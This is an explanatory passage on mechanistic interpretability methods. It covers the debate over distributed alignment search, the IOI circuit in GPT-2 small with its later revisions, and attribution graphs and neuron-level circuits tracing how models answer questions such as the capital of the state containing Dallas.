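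Wu and colleagues reply that such directions are real properties of distributed representations, not illusions. They point out that the first check can reject a good direction. In the toy network, v = (0, 0, 1) selects h₃, the value that really carries x. But part of this direction lies in the space that the output step ignores, because changes in h₂ and h₃ can cancel out. After removing that part, the patch from 5 to 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also argue that the MLP direction never succeeded, since it changed the answer in only 4% of cases, compared with 75% for the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues still consider the 47% drop in the logit difference important, because several components usually contribute to the same task and three effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

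The two sides disagree more about the word "illusion" than about GPT-2. Both find name order in the residual stream, and Wu and colleagues also conclude that the MLP block carries hardly any of it. Their counterexample weakens the check that removes part of a direction, but it doesn't explain the −8% result from patching the whole block. If patching a direction has a large effect but patching the whole activation that contains it has none, the researcher should suspect a dormant pathway. The residual stream is safer to search because everything that earlier layers add at that position passes through it.

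Wu and colleagues make a separate criticism that applies to any use of DAS. In an experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. That test shows little more than whether some direction can make the model give the other answer. The IOI directions don't have this problem, because the prompts used to test them had new names, objects and sentence templates.

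### Can a flexible enough map fit any algorithm?

DAS allows only rotations, so it assumes that each variable occupies a set of directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit the map to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, essentially any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes that every layer preserves all information about the prompt and has, for each possible answer, an activation that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map could then implement the algorithm itself, rather than find it in the network, by recognizing the prompt from its activation, computing the algorithm's answer after the swap, and choosing an activation that makes the network give that answer.

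Their experiments show that such maps can be learned. One task was the four-item comparison from the start of this section, with vectors in place of letters. IIA fell sharply in the network's third layer with rotations, but was nearly perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps. Even networks with random weights scored over 80%. On IOI, nonlinear maps reached 100% in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. But for an algorithm that first copies one of the four vectors, IIA stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still being too small.

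One reply is to test the map on data it wasn't trained on. When the training and test prompts for IOI used different names, the nonlinear map's IIA was low. Sutter and colleagues report this themselves and conclude that generalization should be central to the method. But the maps did generalize to new prompts with familiar names, so the test set has to differ from the training set in whatever the map could have memorized.

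Another reply is to keep the map linear. As Pythia-410M learned IOI, the linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy, while the most flexible map scored close to 100% from the beginning. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that, as of August 2025, no pretrained language model was known to store a causal variable nonlinearly, although small networks trained on special tasks do. This is weak evidence, since most searches have used linear methods. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) keeps to linear subspaces partly because of Sutter and colleagues' result and partly because the size of a linear edit is easy to compare with the changes that ordinary prompts produce.

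Both replies still require an assumption about how networks store information. Linear maps are a reasonable default, but Sutter and colleagues found that they too sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of map on a copy of the network with random weights. If the IIA is just as high for the random copy, it is not evidence of what the real network learned.

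### Matching a failed test to a fault

A low IIA may only mean that the researcher looked in the wrong place, as with the single neurons in the four-letter network. If a search over layers, positions and subspaces doesn't help, the hypothesis probably needs to change. What to change depends on how the test failed:

| Result of the swap | Likely fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The output moves in the predicted direction, but not far enough | A missing component | Look for other components that carry the variable, and swap them together |
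| The swap works on the original prompts but fails on new ones that the label should cover | A label that is too broad | List narrower labels, and write prompts on which they disagree |
| The swap works for some groups of prompts and fails for others | Two mechanisms on different inputs | Sort the prompts, and explain each group separately |
| The output changes reliably, but to an answer that the model did not predict | The wrong variable | Find a variable that predicts the answers that did appear |

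The first row is the hardest to interpret because a weak effect can also come from self-repair. If patching the whole residual stream at that position has the expected effect but patching the listed components doesn't, the list is incomplete.

A single new prompt, about a bus, showed that "plural subject" was too broad a label for head A in the toy model of "is" and "are".

An unexpected answer can help a researcher revise a hypothesis, as the belief study shows. Suppose a researcher had first proposed the simpler idea that the final token holds the name of the drink throughout the later layers. Patching at layer 40 should then give "tea", but it gives "beer". "Beer" is the first drink in the original story, which suggests that the token holds a position. Random words would have been harder to interpret, because the patch might just have damaged the model.

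### Sorting the inputs by whether the hypothesis holds

An IIA between chance and 100% is hard to act on, because the average doesn't show which prompts failed. In May 2026, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, proposed a way to find out:

1. Keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, so that a failure counts against the hypothesis and not against the model.
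2. Find an alignment whose IIA is better than chance but not perfect.
3. Connect two prompts if swapping the variable works in both directions between them. Then search for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the possible pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new prompt belongs to the bucket. If it succeeds, the boundary is probably real, and the properties it relies on help to explain what the hypothesis is missing.

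They first tried this on a logic task with a known structure. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate

o₅ = (o₁ and o₂) or o₃

where each of o₁, o₂ and o₃ is true half the time. They began with a hypothesis that contained only the final answer, o₅, and aligned it to an early site where its IIA was about 78%. The prompts fell into two buckets. In one, "o₁ and o₂" was always false, and in the other it was always true. Swaps worked within each bucket but often failed between them.

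This pattern fits a site that holds only o₃. When "o₁ and o₂" is false, o₃ and o₅ are the same, so the site seems to hold the answer. Such a site would score about 81%. If o₃ is true in the source prompt, the swap always gives the predicted answer. If o₃ is false, the swap does so only when "o₁ and o₂" has the same value in both prompts, which has probability 5/8. The total is 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8 ≈ 0.81, so a score of around 80% can come from a site that holds o₃ instead of the answer.

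Li and colleagues added a variable for "o₁ and o₂", repeated the procedure on it and found an earlier site that separated out o₁. Two rounds recovered the whole formula. They also distinguished this formula from "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", which gives the same answers but uses different intermediate steps.

The second task resembles the belief study. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read a list of ten groups, each with a person, a container and a drink, and had to retrieve one item. The hypothesis was that the model finds the item by its group's position in the list. The model answered over 98% of the questions correctly, but only 24% of prompt pairs were connected. The main bucket contained mostly questions about the first three groups and the last one, and most questions about the middle six fell outside it. A classifier that used only the position selected new prompts with an IIA of 90%, and one that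 used features from a sparse autoencoder reached 98%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found the weakness in the middle of the list by hand. This weakness suggests that ordering IDs, which Prakash and colleagues tested with two or three characters, may not be enough to explain retrieval from longer lists.

In the third task, Li and colleagues tested a direction-finding method related to DAS on facts about cities. They used it to try to isolate a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B for a city's language, separate from its country, continent and time zone. The IIA on new prompts was only 14%. Sorting produced one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, while swaps between the remaining cities mostly failed. They conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general.

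The high scores inside those two buckets are weaker evidence than they seem. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so a subspace unrelated to language would also score highly. The same applies to the logic bucket where "o₁ and o₂" is always true, because the answer there is also always true. A high score within a bucket supports the hypothesis only if the variable takes different values there, as position does in the main bucket for Gemma.

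Sorting also selects prompts because they passed the test, so their high IIA isn't new evidence for the hypothesis. Using the classifier to choose new prompts before running the swaps on them partly solves this problem. The researcher still has to supply the task and a first hypothesis. Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable, and with several interacting variables, small errors could add up until no large bucket is left.

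## A full example: how GPT-2 small picks the right name

In 2022, Wang and colleagues published a circuit-level explanation of how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). It is still the standard example of the method in a trained language model. *CircuitKIT* (2026) calls IOI the most replicated task in circuit discovery research, though AI agents tested on it may have memorized the answer because it is so well known. Wang and colleagues combined patching with decoding at almost every step and reported where their account failed, which gave later researchers specific flaws to correct.

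### The task and the baseline

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random single-token names, places and objects. The counterfactual prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name repeats and no answer is right.

On average, GPT-2 small gives the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the repeated name's. The 99.3% success rate mentioned earlier comes from comparing only these two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it also counts an answer as wrong when some third word gets the highest logit.

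### Working backwards from the output

Wang and colleagues first looked for the heads that affect the logits directly. They used path patching to replace each head's direct contribution at the final word, "to", with its value from a counterfactual prompt. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference a lot, while replacing 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

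Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary". The more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its logit, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, applied only the weights that determine what a head copies, and decoded the result into a ranked list of words. The name was among the top five over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers.

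Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower the logits of those names. They passed the same copying test 98% of the time when the sign of their output was reversed. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they help the model avoid confident mistakes.

The copying test doesn't explain why name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Value vectors hold what a head copies, but its attention depends on how well a query vector at the current position matches a key vector at each earlier position. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These heads attend from the final word mainly to the second "John". Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, "John").

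The S-inhibition heads could be carrying the repeated name itself, or the position where it first appeared. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues patched in the four heads' outputs from altered prompts. For example, swapping the two names in the opening clause keeps "John" as the repeated name but changes where it first appears. The logit differences after each patch were:

| Name signal | Position signal points to the first "John" | Position signal points to "Mary" |
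|---|---|---|
| "John" | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two signals nearly add up:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99n

Here p is +1 if the position signal points to the first "John" and −1 if it points to "Mary", and n is +1, 0 or −1 for the three rows of the table. The average error is 7% of the baseline. Position matters more than twice as much as the name, and a wrong position signal alone makes the model prefer "John". Patching from prompts with longer openings left the logit difference at 3.57, so the signal probably represents the distance between the two mentions of "John" rather than an absolute position. Both sides of the dispute over dormant pathways found information about the order of the names just after layer 8, where two of the S-inhibition heads write.

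The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so other heads must bring its position to the second "John". Patching the S-inhibition heads' values revealed four candidates. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which Wang and colleagues called duplicate-token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", the word after the first "John". They are induction heads, like the later head in the "Mr D urs ley" circuit, so they depend on an earlier head writing at "went" that the previous token was "John". Path patching to the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 found two heads that do this, the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11.

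On repeated sequences of random tokens, all these heads showed the attention patterns that their labels predict. Wang and colleagues then tested what information the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on. Patching in their outputs from prompts with a different position signal had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching in outputs from prompts with another repeated name in the same position had less than 8%. So these heads supply the position signal. The label "induction head" would not have revealed this role, because induction heads usually help predict the next word of a repeated sequence, which here would be "went".

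Finally, Wang and colleagues ablated all three known name movers to check whether they had missed any. Surprisingly, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and selected eight heads that now contributed most to the right answer, which they called backup name movers. The label describes what these heads do after the ablation. In the intact model, only four of them behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two copy both names about equally, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John".

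### The algorithm on one sentence

Three more heads with less distinct attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) bring the total to 26. Wang and colleagues proposed that the circuit implements three steps:

1. Find the names in the sentence.
2. Exclude any name that appears more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the heads do this as follows:

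- At "went", the previous-token heads record that the preceding word was "John".
- At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and the induction heads use the record at "went" to find the same place. Both write where "John" first appeared.
- At "to", the S-inhibition heads copy this information from the second "John" and change the name movers' queries, which steers their attention away from "John".
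- The name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. The negative name movers lower it somewhat, but "Mary" still wins.

### How complete the account was

With every head outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, so the circuit's faithfulness was 87%. This test left all MLP blocks intact, but the task depends on them too. Ablating the first MLP block alone reversed the model's preference. The later blocks seemed unimportant when ablated one at a time, but ablating all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore explains how attention heads move information between words, but not what the MLP blocks do with that information.

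Miller and colleagues, who showed how much this figure depends on the type of ablation, also found that it was higher for prompts that mention the repeated name first and that it rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages. The test that best matches the hypothesis, which ablates individual connections at the specified positions, gave a median well above 100%.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful than the full circuit, coming within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads from both the simple circuit and the model, they found that the model had other ways to find the answer. The full circuit passed this test but failed when they searched for the most damaging sets, which produced the gap of 3.09 mentioned earlier. These sets mixed heads from different classes, for example two name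 movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, so Wang and colleagues couldn't tell what the circuit was missing.

Every head passed the minimality test, though some did so narrowly. Two backup heads each changed the circuit's logit difference by about 0.04, or 1% of the model's logit difference. Removing name mover 9.6 after the other two name movers had been removed raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Head 9.6 still passed because the test measures only the size of the change.

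Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction of the algorithm on new prompts. If the model excludes repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. With "John" in the added sentence, the figure was only 0.4%, so extra text alone wasn't the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing about the circuit.

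The evidence is stronger for some labels than for others:

| Heads | Located by their effect on | Decoded from | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | The logits | Attention to "Mary" | They copy names in general |
| Negative name movers | The logits | Attention to names and the sign of the output | They lower the names they attend to, but hedging is a guess |
| S-inhibition | The name movers' queries | Attention to the second "John" | They carry position and name signals, but why they attend there is unknown |
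| Duplicate-token and induction | The S-inhibition heads' values | Attention to the first "John" or the next word | They supply the position signal, but how they compute it is unknown |
| Previous-token | The induction heads' keys | Attention to the preceding word | The same attention pattern appears on random text |
| Backup name movers | The logits, after ablating the name movers | Mixed attention patterns | They compensate for the ablation, but how is unknown |

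Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, object that the study doesn't fully state the assumptions behind its causal claims. One is that an intervention doesn't activate dormant parallel pathways. The backup heads give good reason to doubt this for IOI, though Wang and colleagues discovered and reported those heads themselves.

### Prompts that break the algorithm

If both names are repeated, the three steps leave no name to output. Yet GPT-2 small still prefers the right name about 89% of the time on prompts that insert a remark such as "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the model's logit difference with the circuit's on such prompts:

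| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with extra connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | none added |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does better than the model on the new prompts because the ablation removes the information that "Mary" repeats too, which leaves only "John" to suppress. In ordinary prompts only "John" repeats, so the circuit includes paths into the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John". In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

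Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuit the model uses on these prompts. They found all 26 original heads again and no important new ones, and had to add only 10 connections for each extra "Mary". The model therefore uses the same heads on the new prompts, but the three-step algorithm doesn't explain how it chooses between two repeated names. The model does better when "Mary" comes first, and head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the choice happens in head 2.2, but their evidence is mainly attention patterns.

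### What the circuit misses when the model is wrong

The original circuit fails to reproduce roughly 85% of the model's errors, so Zhang and colleagues searched for heads that it omits. Restoring 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of reproduced errors from 14% to 75% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of similar structure reproduced at most 41% of the errors. Favouring the repeated name reproduced 20%, so the restored heads do more than make the circuit err more often.

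Some of these heads bring in information about the object being given, which the three-step algorithm doesn't use. Zhang and colleagues took 137 newly reproduced errors and replaced only this information with its value from a prompt about a snack, for instance "gave a snack to" instead of "gave a bone to". The circuit then gave the right name on 107 of them. When the researchers held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passes through those heads. The researchers don't know which property of the object matters.

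### New labels for the negative and backup heads

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 10.7 on ordinary web text and describes it more broadly than as a "negative name mover". If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that appearance and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again, and lowering its logit makes "war" more likely. In IOI, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the head lowers the logit of "Mary".

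To test the label, McDougall and colleagues removed everything head 10.7 does except this mechanism, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. This is much broader evidence than the original label had, but it doesn't explain when the head suppresses a word strongly or weakly.

Copy suppression also explains part of the compensation that surprised Wang and colleagues. Ablating the name movers weakens the "Mary" prediction, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on IOI to the two negative heads. This part of the effect doesn't require dropout, the practice of randomly disabling parts of a network during training, because copy suppression also appears in models trained without it. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout teaches the model to compensate.

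Researchers still disagree about the backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats them as dormant components that take over after damage. It ranks each head by how much its ablation effect grows once the three name movers are removed. This ranking places a documented backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. Removing the name movers while holding the selected heads at their usual outputs sharply reduced the logit difference, which confirms that these heads do much of the repair.

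Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They changed the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 gradually, from their values on the original prompt (λ = 1) to their values on a prompt with the names exchanged (λ = −1). They then fitted a line to the contribution E of each later head:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the head's contribution at λ = 0, where the two name movers no longer favour either name. Moving λ from 1 to 0 takes away their signal. If a head switches on only after damage, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. If it always counteracts the name movers, its contribution should follow a straight line with a negative γ, as it did for seven of the ten heads in the later layers. For head 10.7, γ was −0.886, so its contribution rises by 0.886 logits when λ goes from 1 to 0. For backup head 11.2, the rise is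 only 0.127.

The case is strong for head 10.7, where it agrees with copy suppression, but weaker for the backup heads. Only four of the original eight are among the seven, all with small slopes. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their data don't rule out other smooth curves. The ranking by Gong and colleagues can't settle the matter, because a head that always opposes the name movers would also become more important after the name movers are removed.

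### Other tasks and models

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared IOI in GPT-2 medium with a task that lists coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. The two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads (78%). Both detect a repeated word, which steers the later heads' attention away from certain positions in IOI and towards certain positions in the colour task. Circuits don't always overlap this much. The same paper notes essentially no overlap in GPT-2 small between IOI and a task whose answer must be greater than a number in the prompt.

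The individual labels may not transfer to other models so well. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues also found a small set of heads that affect the logits directly, but not all of them attend to the two names. Another group found an IOI circuit of 14 heads in Pythia-160M, including head 2.6, which the group labeled a previous-token head. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked this head on 150 samples of general text in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. It attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, so the label is at best incomplete.

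## Tracing circuits through named features or neurons

Wang and colleagues first located attention heads, then worked out labels for them. This order works less well for MLP blocks, because each block does too many things for one label to describe. Other researchers instead start by splitting the model's activity into small units with readable labels, then trace how these units influence one another on a particular prompt.

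Neurons are the obvious units for a circuit, but many of them fire on inputs that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. If that is right, researchers need a second network to separate the concepts. Anthropic, which develops Claude, based its 2025 circuit-tracing method on this idea. By late 2026, several groups were arguing that neurons had been suitable units all along.

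### Three ways to learn features

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

In the traditional version, g sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.

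Suppose a model stores three concepts in two coordinates, along the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The first coordinate responds to all three concepts, so it has no single meaning. An SAE can take the dot product of the activation with each direction and set negative results to zero. If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0) and the dot products are 2, −1 and −1, so the SAE correctly outputs (2, 0, 0). If the first two concepts are each present with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The SAE picks out the right concepts but reconstructs the activation at only half its size. Superposition works best when few concepts are present at once, and even a good SAE leaves some error.

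An SAE describes an activation, but not the computation that produced it. A feature before an MLP block affects a feature after it through thousands of neurons, and the strength of the effect changes with the input. A **transcoder** avoids this problem by imitating the block, using sparse features to predict the block's output from its input. Each feature has one vector for reading and one for writing, so researchers can calculate how strongly one feature feeds another without tracing the effect through individual neurons.

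If a model strengthens the same concept in five successive layers, ordinary transcoders may show it as five features. A **cross-layer transcoder** (CLT) can show it as one, because each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it with two equations:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

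ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the feature strengths, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. The matrices E and D contain the vectors for reading and writing. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimizes

Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖D_i‖ · a_i)

where y_ℓ is the real MLP output, D_i contains everything feature i writes, and λ and c are constants. Since tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature costs hardly more than a fairly active one, so the penalty mainly limits how many features are active.

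Tracing a circuit with a CLT first requires training the CLT, which takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues think the simpler circuits justify this compute, but they accept that the same tracing method can give useful results with ordinary transcoders or even neurons.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which units influenced which others as a model chose its next token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues start with a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads but uses the CLT's predictions in place of the MLP outputs. For a small 18-layer model, their largest CLT had 10 million features, and the resulting replacement model gave the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones.

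A model that agrees half the time can't explain a particular answer, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt. It differs from the general one in two ways:

- It adds an error term to each predicted MLP output, equal to the difference between the real output and the prediction.
- It freezes the attention patterns and the normalization factors at their values from the original run.

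The local replacement model then reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would guarantee it even if the transcoder were useless.

The graph's nodes are the active features, the token embeddings (the tokens' starting vectors), the error terms and the output logits. An edge from source s to target t has the weight

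A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation. The factor w adds up every linear route from what the source writes to what the target reads, including routes through the frozen attention heads. A backward pass from the target, with all nonlinear operations held fixed, gives these factors for every source.

The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a threshold of 2 and three incoming edges:

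| Source | Activation | w | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "state" feature | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Error term | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The total input to the "Texas" feature is 3.5, which exceeds the threshold, so the feature's activation is also 3.5. Without the "Dallas" feature, the total would be 1.5, which is below the threshold, and the "Texas" feature would switch off. Removing "Dallas" would therefore lower the activation by 3.5, more than the edge weight of 2. An edge weight is the source's share of a feature's input on this prompt, so measuring the effect of removing the source requires an intervention.

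About a hundred features are active at each token, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. With the default settings, it removes about nine in ten nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges may remain. Researchers then label the features based on the texts that activate them and group similar ones by hand into supernodes. The simple diagrams in published papers show these supernodes, so the diagrams depend on the researchers' judgement as well as on the algorithm.

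Finally, the researchers change the grouped features in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a CLT with 30 million features. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could work out that the state is Texas and then find its capital, or it could have memorized a direct link from similar sentences in its training data.

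The graph supports the first account. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate a group that makes the model say a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both activate a "say Austin" group. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that this two-step route exists alongside a shortcut.

They tested the graph by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its original value. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model output other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model output answers that weren't capitals. Negative values push a feature further than ordinary ablation does, so these tests are better evidence for the direction of an effect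 than for its normal size.

Swapping features gave stronger evidence for the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues traced a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorized link from Dallas to Austin, this swap would not have changed the answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit.

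Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of these interventions, which makes it harder to fit an explanation to the results. But the method guarantees some agreement between the graph and the interventions. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so they pick an intervention layer and hold all earlier activations at fixed, perturbed values, which forces the direct effects up to that layer to agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

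Researchers can also use the method to refute their own first hypothesis. Claude completed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to improvise, choosing a word that fitted the rhyme and the meaning only at the end of the line, but the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break. They suppressed these features and added one for "green", at one token position at a time. The final word's probability changed only when they intervened at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan, or the CLT lacks features for some of the planned words.

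### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does. They show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common those mechanisms are.

Freezing attention is a serious omission because the graph includes the information that heads copy between tokens, but not why they attend where they do. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work mainly by steering the name movers' attention away from "John". An attribution graph could show "Mary" reaching the output without showing the step that ruled out "John".

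Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem with a made-up acronym. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading to features for a letter in the right place. "National" has very little influence, even though the model has to skip its initial, which is already in the prompt. The researchers suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing where heads attend.

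*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds this missing part to the graphs. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. If the residual streams at both tokens are sums of features, and normalization is fixed, the score splits into one term for each pair of features. Researchers can then see, for example, whether a head attends to a name because a "looking for a name" feature at one token matches a "name" feature at the other.

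Other gaps remain:

- Error terms have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one stops there.
- Only active features appear. If one feature keeps another switched off, the graph shows no sign of the second.
- A graph describes one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the weights between features directly, since these are the same for every prompt. Many of the connections they found were hard to interpret, although the approach worked for the addition of small numbers.
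- The replacement model may reach the right output by a different mechanism from the original. Interventions can expose this, but only for the parts of the graph that the researchers test.

The method can be used without access to Claude. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe independent software libraries that build attribution graphs for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### The same circuit in neurons

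Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without training a transcoder. They wrote 50 questions of this kind and used RelP, without a counterfactual prompt, to estimate each neuron's contribution to the sum of the five highest logits. They kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum, except for 12 they excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question.

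Every neuron already had an automatically generated description. From the 257, Arora and colleagues picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The match is striking given the different model and kind of unit, but Arora and colleagues knew the six groups beforehand and used only 9% of the neurons. Some neurons also match their group's name only loosely. The "Dallas" group has two neurons, one mostly about Houston and one about various places in Texas, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is "words ending in 'un'".

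Interventions gave firmer support. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fits the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer. That group may be unimportant here, since "Dallas" alone could be enough to suggest Texas, or other neurons may carry the same information.

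They also tested one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 on all 50 questions. Adjusting this neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state for most of them, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The state must therefore be available to the model at that point, as the two-step account predicts.

### Are neurons good enough?

Arora and colleagues directly compared MLP neurons with SAE features on subject-verb agreement. In the Llama 3.1 8B base model, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over four sentence types. Matching this took about as many SAE features.

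Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs for two reasons. First, researchers had usually compared learned features with the coordinates of an MLP block's output, not with its neurons, where the nonlinear function acts. Using the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they had used integrated gradients, and replacing it with RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs. The SAEs in this comparison came from one published set, so better SAEs might still outperform neurons.

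Neurons also avoid some problems of learned features. Using them introduces no reconstruction error and requires no extra training. One concept can split into several narrow learned features, and one learned feature can absorb cases that another should cover. For instance, a "city" feature might stay off for Dallas because a separate "Dallas" feature already covers it, which would mislead anyone relying on the "city" label.

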